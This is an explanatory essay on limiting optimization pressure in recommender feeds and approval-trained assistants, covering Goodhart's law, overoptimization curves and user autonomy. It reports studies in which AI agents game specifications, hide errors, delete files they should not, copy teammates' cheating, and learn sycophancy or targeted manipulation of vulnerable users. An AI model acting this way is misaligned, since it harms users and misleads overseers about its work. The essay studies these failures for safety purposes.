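# Deliberately limited optimization as a safeguard for user autonomy

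## What is deliberately limited optimization, and what is it meant to protect?

In deliberately limited optimization, the designers of an AI system choose not to push it as far as they could towards the highest score on its measure of success. This matters when the measure is only a proxy for what people want, as it usually is for recommender systems, which choose what appears in a feed, and for AI assistants, which developers tune on signs of human approval. Supporters hope that this restraint leaves a system less room to raise its score at its users' expense.

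A short-video feed shows what this restraint could look like. *Beyond a Scalar* (2026), a paper on short-video ranking, describes watch time as the main engagement signal on such platforms, because they log it for nearly every video they show and their predictions of it directly shape the ranking. Suppose a feed has 500 candidate videos and ten places to fill. To optimize fully, it would estimate how long the viewer would watch each video and show the ten with the highest estimates. To optimize less, it could pick ten at random from the top fifty, or accept any video with an estimate above twenty seconds and order them by posting date. Both of these methods still use the prediction, but they give up some expected watch time to make it less likely that a video is shown merely because it is an extreme case of whatever holds attention.

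Whether that is a good trade depends on what watch time leaves out. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025), a paper from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, notes that platforms widely use watch time as a stand-in for satisfaction, although a video's length and popularity and the viewer's own habits all distort it. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) imagines someone who skips one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The log would show the same twelve seconds whether they enjoyed the video and wanted more, found it eye-catching but thought such videos a waste of time, hated it, or stopped because their spouse started talking to them.

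### How a recommender works

Platforms differ in the details of their recommenders less than their reputations suggest, according to Narayanan (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. A cheap filter first cuts the full stock of items, often millions, to a few hundred candidates. A model then predicts how likely this user is to respond to each candidate in various ways, mostly from how similar users responded to similar posts. The system combines the predictions into one score,

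score(user, item) = Σ wₐ · P(action a | user, item),

where each wₐ is a weight that engineers set for an action such as a like or a share. In a simplified version that Brown reproduces, a like counts 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, and a likely piece of clickbait loses up to 10 points. The feed shows the highest scores first, after some adjustment so that one poster does not fill the screen.

LinkedIn's feed follows this pattern. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes a model that predicts how likely each candidate post is to get a long look, a like, a comment or a share, then weights and combines those predictions. X's published code for its For You feed (2026) also retrieves posts first, then ranks them.

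The last step is retraining, in which the user's responses to today's feed become data for tomorrow's predictions. These data accumulate quickly. Narayanan calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. Because people can respond only to what the system shows them, its past selections shape the data used to make later ones.

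### How developers tune an assistant on approval

An assistant begins as a language model, a program trained to predict text. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes the standard method for turning it into an assistant. Developers first train the model on example answers. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Finally, they adjust the assistant to make answers with high predicted approval more likely. Comparisons work better than scores out of ten because people score inconsistently, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. The reward model reduces the cost of collecting human judgments.

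The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). In the usual formulation, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the predicted chance that a person prefers y to a rival answer y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

Two answers with equal scores have even odds of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73 percent chance. During the final stage, the assistant can produce vast numbers of answers that no person reads. The training rewards predicted approval, and approval itself is only a sign that the answer was good.

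On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the new version aimed to please users, not only by flattering them but also by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. In passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes had weakened its primary signal.

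### Proxy, true value and optimization pressure

Watch time and the reward model's score are both proxies. A proxy is a measurable score that designers tune a system to raise in place of the true value, which they can't measure directly. The true value is what people want, such as the benefit a user would endorse on reflection. Optimization pressure is how strongly the system's choices are selected for a high proxy score.

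For language models, pressure has a convenient dial. In best-of-n, a system draws n answers y₁, …, yₙ from a model and returns the one with the highest reward:

y = yₖ, where k maximizes r(x, yₖ).

With n = 1 the proxy has no influence. As n grows, the chosen answer scores higher and the system's behaviour moves further from that of the original model. KL divergence measures the distance. For a new distribution q and an original p it is

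D(q ‖ p) = the average, over answers y drawn from q, of log(q(y) / p(y)),

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as q favours answers that were rare under p.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) consider a model with two equally likely answers, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws produce it, so its probability falls to 1/2ⁿ. The divergence is then log 2 − h(1/2ⁿ), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

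| n | Chance of the worse answer | KL divergence (nats) | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.685 | 1.403 |

The last column gives a formula that researchers had commonly treated as the exact divergence. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), for instance, uses it to express the degree of optimization. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In the two-answer case, the true value never exceeds log 2, about 0.693, while the formula grows without limit. The two values are close when each possible answer is improbable, as with long passages of text, because repeated draws then rarely produce the same answer.

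They also proved that the chosen answer scores higher on the reward than a fresh draw from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. That limit is 67 percent for n = 2 and 91 percent for n = 10, so by this measure, draws after the first few can add little. KL divergence is an imperfect measure of optimization pressure, though, because it counts any change in behaviour, including changes that don't improve the proxy score.

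### Autonomy and manipulation

A person can be autonomous without being free of influence. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, draw on two families of philosophical accounts. One holds that people act autonomously when they act on motives they endorse on reflection. It owes much to Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. The other requires responsiveness to reasons, meaning that a person can understand the reasons for and against an action and be guided by them. The first has difficulty with manipulation, because a manipulator may bring someone to endorse a motive the manipulator planted. Defenders of the second struggle to distinguish, without being arbitrary, causes of behaviour that defeat autonomy from ordinary influences. For most purposes the accounts combine well enough to define user autonomy as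 a person's ability to form, examine and act on goals they endorse.

Bonicalzi and colleagues identify three ways in which recommenders may compromise it:

- They may manipulate or deceive users, getting round their defences to steer them towards an outcome that someone else has chosen.
- They may reshape users' identity. The system sorts people into categories and feeds each category back to them, until someone sees themselves as, say, an avid consumer of a kind of news that once mattered little to them.
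- They may harm knowledge and critical thinking, through misleading content or through a diet so uniform that users lose practice in meeting opposing views.

The same philosophers argue that a recommendation isn't wrong merely because it leads people to choose something they otherwise wouldn't have. Friends' recommendations do that too, and a good filter can help an overwhelmed person choose better.

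Whether influence counts as manipulation depends mainly on its method. Brown takes up an account that defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to steer them towards the manipulator's ends. He illustrates it with a leaked Facebook strategy document about detecting when young people feel "stressed" or "defeated", information that advertisers could use to time their approach. This account is harder to apply to automated ranking, because there may be no manipulator with a plan. Narayanan gives the example of advertisements showing earwax and toenail fungus, which he says almost certainly result from optimizing click rates and not from anyone's malice. We can cover such cases by defining manipulation by its method alone, as influence that works by exploiting a person's weaknesses or ignorance instead of informing their judgement. Under this definition, designers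 might also be able to reduce manipulation without first settling whether a machine can have intentions.

Harm to autonomy differs from dissatisfaction. A shopping site that keeps advertising garden tools to someone who has just bought a set is irritating, but it does not interfere with their goals or judgement. A viewer may spend a contented evening watching videos that play on an insecurity they would rather be rid of. Regret is useful but imperfect evidence of harm to autonomy, because a change in what people want can also change what they regret. A satisfaction survey therefore cannot settle whether a feed respects its users' autonomy, and a limit that makes the feed duller does not by itself harm their autonomy.

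### Ways to hold back

Researchers have proposed many designs, several of which the online forum LessWrong collects under the heading *Mild Optimization*. Most use one or more of these devices:

- Accept what passes a threshold: the system takes an option that meets a set standard, its aspiration level, and looks no further, which is known as satisficing.
- Choose at random among good options: a quantilizer, for example, draws from the top fraction of a reference set of ordinary actions.
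- Stay near a reference: training subtracts a penalty that grows as the system's behaviour departs from a trusted starting point.
- Stop early: developers end the training, or cap n in best-of-n, while the proxy could still rise.
- Plan less far ahead: the system counts the response to the next item and ignores how that item might change what the user wants next month.
- Add variety: the feed includes items that ranking by predicted engagement alone would leave out.

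Industry already does some of this for its own reasons. *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (2026) describes predicting immediate responses as the dominant practice in industrial recommenders, and proposes a longer horizon. Variety is also routine. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on recommender training, lists it among the business objectives of the usual final re-ranking stage, and Brown observes that it typically serves long-term engagement. Variety used for that purpose is simply better optimization. It becomes a limit only where it exceeds the amount that best serves long-term engagement, as it might in *Beyond Algorethics* (2025), which discusses diversity and randomization as protections for users' independent decisions.

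### Limiting the strength or correcting the target

All these devices reduce the proxy's influence. The obvious alternative is to choose a better proxy. YouTube did this in 2012, when it replaced clicks with watch time because optimizing for clicks had filled the site with lurid thumbnails. After its GPT-4o update, OpenAI similarly promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

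Corrections have a mixed record. In 2018 Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, hoping to favour friends and family, and divisive posts reached more people. It cut this to 1.5 times in 2020 but still weighted comments heavily, which Narayanan suspects rewarded divisive posts again. Asking users what they want helps only in part. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter's ranking, found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected for them. Ranking by their stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content but may have strengthened echo chambers.

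Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that correcting the target can never be enough and that optimization itself needs a limit. They argue that no formal target captures human intent perfectly, and that nobody can locate in advance the point at which Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once it becomes a target, takes hold. This argument supports caution better than it supports any particular limit, because if the breaking point is unknown, designers can't tell whether a given limit is safe. A limit also leaves a bad target in place. For example, a system that chooses at random among the fifty most gripping videos still favors gripping videos. Designers can both correct the target and limit optimization, and a better target should make a looser limit tolerable.

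The case for limiting optimization therefore depends on whether doing so reduces the exploitation of proxies and the manipulation of users, and on how much usefulness people lose as a result.

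## Why can pushing harder on a proxy make results worse?

Designers choose a proxy because it tends to rise and fall with the true value. Before a feed starts selecting videos for watch time, people probably get more out of the ones they watch for longer. Selecting for watch time can weaken or reverse that pattern. The economist Charles Goodhart, after whom Goodhart's law is named, made the same point about monetary policy in 1975.

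### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a classification that Garrabrant had drawn up with David Manheim.

The mildest, *regressional* Goodhart, requires only noise. A feed's estimates of watch time are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the top of the ranking fills up with videos whose estimates were too high. Viewers therefore like them less than the system predicted. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the disappointment for a proxy that equals the true value X plus an independent error Z, where both follow bell curves. On average, the fraction of an option's lead on the proxy that is real is

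Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, a video that scores ten points above average is about five points better than average. A higher score still predicts a better video, so under these assumptions noise makes designers overestimate how good the selected videos are, but it never makes harder selection counterproductive.

*Causal* Goodhart arises when the proxy is correlated with the true value but does not cause it. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example for assistants. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and the assistant then learns to write longer answers that are no more informative.

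In *extremal* Goodhart, the link between proxy and goal holds over the range people have observed but fails outside it. Suppose longer answers were better among those that human raters compared. The reward model may infer that longer is always better, and training can then push the assistant to lengths that no rater ever saw. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. Similarly, an extra ten minutes of viewing may be a sign of enjoyment in someone who watches for half an hour a day, but of trouble sleeping in someone who watches for nine hours.

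In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone deliberately games the proxy. Video creators do this when they learn what a ranking rewards and write their titles to match. An assistant can do it too. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested whether a customer-service agent would withhold its rating link from angry customers, who were likely to give it a low score.

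Demski and Garrabrant claim that, roughly speaking, the four forms appear in order as optimization power increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They offer this as a rule of thumb without deriving it. The order is plausible for failures that come from a system's own search, since noise affects even weak selection, while a system has to search widely before it reaches untested territory or finds options that game the measure. But outsiders can exploit even a weak system. YouTube's lurid thumbnails, for example, were a response to a ranking that was crude by today's standards. A platform that limits its own optimization can therefore still face adversarial failure from the people who post on it.

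### Why the size of extreme errors matters

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a formal account. Let G be the goal, meaning the true value, and let M be the proxy. The paper first defines the discrepancy ξ as G − M, but its proofs use ξ = M − G, so a large positive ξ means that the proxy overrates an option.

They model optimization as a threshold m on the proxy M. The system keeps only options with M > m, and stronger optimization means a higher m. They then track how the average value of the goal G among the remaining options, E[G | M > m], changes as m rises. In two of the four cases, they also check whether the proxy still correlates with the goal among those options.

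| Case | Correlation among the survivors | Average goal as the bar rises |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below a level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

In the benign case, the very best-scoring options are all excellent, and their scores differ so little that the differences no longer help to tell them apart.

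Which case applies depends largely on tails, the parts of a distribution far from its average. Extreme values become rare very quickly in a thin tail, such as a bell curve's, and much more slowly in a heavy one. When an option has an enormous proxy score, either its true value or its discrepancy is enormous, and it is more likely to be the one with the heavier tail. Suppose the chance that the true value exceeds x is e^−x, while the chance that the discrepancy exceeds x is 1/x³. The true value then exceeds 20 about once in 485 million options and the discrepancy once in 8,000, so nearly every option that scores above 20 has an inflated score. If the discrepancy is independent of the true value, those options are about average in true value, which is the weak case.

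Pushing harder can also be harmless. If the goal has a heavy tail and an independent discrepancy has a thin one, Goodhart's law is absent. If both follow bell curves, they share the credit for a high score. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that, when the goal varies more than the discrepancy,

E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

for a high bar, where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance. With c = 0 and a twice as large as b, two-thirds of the score is real however high the bar goes. This is the benign case, and a limit on optimization would only throw value away.

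The condition on the variances is essential. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier in the formula is −0.25, so harder selection lowers the goal even though both tails are thin. Because the covariance is negative, the proxy overrates bad options most. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong case, the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and also tends to be large where the goal is small. The average goal falls roughly as (η/m)^(s − 1), where η sets the scale of the discrepancy and a larger s means a thinner tail. With η = 1 and the bar m at 10, the average goal is about 0.01 for s = 3 and 0.001 for s = 4. A thinner tail makes the outcome worse in this example, the reverse of what happens when goal and discrepancy are independent.

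Feed designers have good reason to worry about this kind of dependence. A misleading title raises clicks and lowers the value of clicking, so the proxy's error and the harm have the same cause. But the theorems describe what eventually happens as the selection threshold rises without limit, and a particular system may never select hard enough to produce that outcome. A feed that picks ten videos from 500 candidates, for example, is far less selective.

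### Where the true score peaked in 2022

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the decline directly. Collecting enough human judgments to see it would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true one. This model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model from the GPT-3 series against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

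The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and setting the starting model's gold score to zero, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gains, β determines how fast the damage grows, and both can depend on the proxy. Setting the slope of the gold score to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

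The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train an assistant on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality.

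Better proxies reduced the decline. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one hardly moved the peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models became capable of them. The gold score also only stands in for human judgment, and the experiment leaves out a second gap that exists in real use, between what raters approve of and what benefits users.

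The decline can also be abrupt. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the capability of agents in several reinforcement learning environments. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. In some environments, behaviour changed abruptly once capability passed a threshold, and true reward dropped sharply. Extrapolating a smooth trend from agents below such a threshold would not predict the drop.

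### Cheating by current models

Developers now train many models to reason through problems at length, using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied how this training affects proxy exploitation. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users or developers don't want. In one, an assistant that sorts a user's email can hide a message recommending a better assistant. In another, a sales agent short of its quota can log invalid sales.

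The first comparison covered four pairs of open models, each consisting of a model before and after this training. In every pair, the later model exploited more often than the earlier one, by 32 to 170 percent. The average relative increase was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models in the reasoning comparison exploited more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

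This is good evidence that exploitation learned or encouraged in training carries over to new tasks. It is weaker evidence that optimization makes models worse overall, because the tests counted exploits and didn't measure usefulness. Some earlier models also struggled too much with the more complicated tasks to cheat on them, so part of the rise may come from greater ability to cheat rather than greater willingness.

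Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 8.0 and 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports more results from the same ranking: 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for one model that scored 4.1), but far too narrow to explain a gap between 1 and 60 percent.

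GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models on the market, yet they are also among the least likely to cheat on these tests. This suggests that more optimization doesn't always lead to more exploitation. Developers can evidently suppress cheating in powerful models, at least on tests like these. The ranking doesn't show whether limiting optimization helps, because nobody outside the companies knows how hard each one optimized its models or what measures it used.

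A low rate of cheating may also rise when conditions change. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that models that almost never used exploits on standard tasks used them more on harder versions, where honest solutions were harder to reach. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent followed. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also found that cheating could be reduced without restraining the models. Simple changes that made the test environments harder to cheat removed 88 percent of the exploits, and the models completed as many tasks as before.

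### Does an unknown breaking point justify a limit?

Maier and colleagues use results like Majka and El-Mhamdi's to argue for a limit on optimization. They note that training is imperfect as well as the target, because models have limited capacity, learn from limited data and stop short of the best solution. A discrepancy between the proxy and the goal is therefore certain, and the harm it does under strong optimization depends on its tail. Nobody can measure that tail without a formal statement of the goal. They add that the discrepancy can grow in every direction the proxy leaves unconstrained, and they treat the strong case as a plausible default. For capable, autonomous systems, they expect the failure to end in an irreversible loss of human control, so they want the limit in place before any sign of trouble.

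The argument is weakest where it infers that an unknown tail is dangerous. Many unconstrained directions don't necessarily make a tail heavy, because the sum of many small, independent errors has a thin tail. The danger comes from errors that are individually huge, tend to occur together, or are largest where the true value is lowest. Clickbait is an example of the last kind, but it doesn't show that such errors dominate every proxy.

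A designer who doesn't know where the peak is should prefer to stop early if overshooting does more harm than stopping short. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, stopping at half the peak distance gives three-quarters of the maximum gain with a quarter of the divergence at the peak. Going to three times the peak distance leaves the model worse than it started by three times the maximum gain, and the curve keeps falling from there. This reasoning depends on the shape of the curve. In the weak case a limit prevents little harm, and in the benign case it gives up real value.

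It also matters whether people can tell when they have passed the breaking point. OpenAI noticed the problem with its flattering GPT-4o update and soon withdrew it. Finding the limit by crossing it is tolerable if someone checks the true value independently of the proxy, and if the damage is slow and reversible. Neither condition holds for the loss of control that Maier and colleagues fear, and a sudden threshold like those Pan and colleagues found would leave little time to react. A video feed is an intermediate case, because its operator can undo a ranking change in an afternoon but not so easily its effects on viewers' habits.

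None of this determines where the limit should be. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity. Setting a margin requires knowing the breaking point, and the evidence on restricting capacity is mixed. Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents exploited the proxy more, but in Gao and colleagues' experiment the language model's size made little difference to the peak, and a smaller reward model made the decline worse.

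Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, come closer to a usable rule by asking how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, no system trained on N comparisons can improve the average true reward by more than

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pN)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The first term in the minimum caps what a shift of size K can achieve. The second arises because the data give no information about answers that nobody compared, so the system can at best pick the finest of those that somebody did. Once K passes roughly log(pN), extra divergence brings no further guaranteed gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the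 logarithm of the data: ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the square-root-and-logarithm pattern accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance.

So designers can work out in advance how a limit should change with the amount of data, though p is idealized and the rule gives a rate of growth more readily than an exact number. The rule also covers only one source of error, a shortage of comparisons. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the gold model itself provided the labels, either exactly or with random noise, so more labels always brought the proxy closer to the truth. A platform's clicks have no such connection to what its users would endorse on reflection, yet with billions of clicks, the rule would permit a great deal of optimization towards them.

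## How does optimization come to manipulate users, and how much of it is needed?

A system tuned on clicks or approval can raise its score at its users' expense by exploiting weaknesses they already have, such as a habit of scrolling for longer than they meant to. It can also change users so that they want whatever is easiest to supply. These two methods call for different limits. A single well-chosen item or answer may be enough to exploit a weakness, but training rewards a system for giving up clicks now to change a user's tastes only if the later clicks also count toward its score.

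### When longer visits are worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Refilling the bowl may give the guest what they want, or it may make things worse if they were hoping the bowl would disappear. Platforms that take longer visits as a sign of satisfaction are making the same guess as a host who refills the bowl.

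Kleinberg and colleagues' model splits each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p the item appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise the decision passes to system 2, which looks ahead. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent on something else, which is worth W. They treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones.

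For a user who decides to visit, these rules imply

average visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items

net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items that system 2 wanted, and the second covers those that system 1 added afterwards. Take someone who wants ten items on average (q = 0.9), with v = 1.5 and W = 1:

| Pull on system 1 (p) | Average visit (items) | Net value to the user |
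|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off, so system 2, which can foresee this, keeps the user from visiting at all. If a platform kept making its items more tempting, visits would lengthen until p passed about 0.83, and then the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people who publicly announce they are deleting an account are often among its heaviest users.

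Nobody's preferences change in this model, and the platform means well, but it mistakenly infers what people want from what they do. The harm begins with the first increase in p, unlike on Gao and colleagues' curves, where optimizing harder helps at first.

Better content can also make visits longer. If p is zero and q rises to about 0.93, the average visit is again 14 items, but it is worth 7 to the user instead of 1. A cap on engagement, which would protect the user in the first case, would here deprive the user of worthwhile content. Kleinberg and colleagues would rather have platforms find out which kind of content they are serving, and even a small amount of additional data may help them do so.

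### Training an assistant on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained assistants on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Most of their experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the assistant on the best-rated sixteenth as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones. The next round started from the newly trained assistant.

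They built four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations between them:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Help with bookings | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | The user tries it and enjoys it | Leave out the drawbacks |
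| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

Before this training, the assistant behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds it began to behave harmfully, and its behaviour then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wondered about selling medicines from work to pay for lottery tickets, and the trained assistant praised the idea. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful with the same training.

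Few real people would reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Some simulated users liked encouragement, which made them exploitable, while the rest preferred the assistant to discourage the habit. Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the assistant learned to encourage harm in that group and behaved properly with everyone else. This raised its ratings without losing the approval of the other 98 percent, who would have rated encouragement poorly.

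In that experiment, notes on each user described the exploitable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Because these descriptions might have made exploitable users easy to identify, Williams and colleagues replaced them with a favourite colour, red for exploitable users and blue for the others. The assistant learned to target the red group even faster. In another version, the openings were identical, so the assistant could identify exploitable users only from the conversation itself. It gave harmful replies in 75 percent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 percent of those with others.

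Averages easily miss this kind of harm. Williams and colleagues ran two standard tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Training often made no difference to the scores, and it made none when 2 percent of users were exploitable. A limit on average KL divergence would have the same problem, because a change of 50 nats confined to 2 percent of conversations adds only 1 nat to the average.

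### Safeguards that partly backfired

Williams and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of user feedback while removing the harm. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. The examples did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer could have become more confident in an assistant that was nearly as harmful as before.

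The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the assistant trained on them. They tried filtering with a plain instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale, and also tried using the vetoed conversations as negative examples. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned instead to discourage people from booking, for example by casting doubt on the trip. This is arguably worse, because a traveller will eventually discover a missing ticket but may never suspect that a remark about the weather hid an error.

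The filters failed for different reasons. In the therapy and political settings, they removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking and advice settings, the filter often missed the manipulation, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

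### How little pressure was enough

Williams and colleagues did not test weaker optimization as a safeguard. They trained until user satisfaction levelled off, then assessed the version with the highest ratings, as a developer might. They report no experiments, even in the appendices, in which training holds the model closer to its original behaviour. The closest comparison is an earlier method that trained only on the best conversations, which gave similar results but more slowly and less reliably.

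Their results still suggest that the pressure needed can be small. Choosing the top sixteenth is gentle compared with choosing the best of 60,000 answers, as Gao and colleagues did, and in most runs each round sampled only 160 starting situations per environment. The method could only amplify differences among replies that the model happened to produce, not search for clever strategies. Slightly more indulgent replies were evidently common enough to start the process, and each round built on the last. To prevent the harm by stopping early, a developer would have had to stop within the first few rounds, while approval was still rising.

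These results depend on feedback that rewards harm. For example, the instructions for an exploitable user with a spending problem said that the user would like the chatbot to affirm a decision to overspend. The booking tool always failed, and people who tried something risky always enjoyed it. The experiments therefore show the effect of training on such feedback, but not how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) that found similar effects with human raters when less was at stake.

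### GPT-4o and the limits of user trials

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is the best-documented case outside the laboratory. Users' feedback clicks were only one of several training signals, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have combined to make the model sycophantic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), the company initially blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effects of the changes, so it's unclear how much the clicks contributed, but it suggests that training on users' approval can do damage even when approval isn't the dominant signal.

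OpenAI's checks failed to catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no dedicated test for sycophancy and sided with the users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

A trial that measures approval is a poor check on a model trained partly on approval, because flattery raises the model's score in both training and the trial. Such trials are also a form of optimization. A company that tests many models and releases the ones users like best is selecting for approval, and limiting how much it optimizes each model in training does not prevent this.

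### Tailored arguments and real decisions

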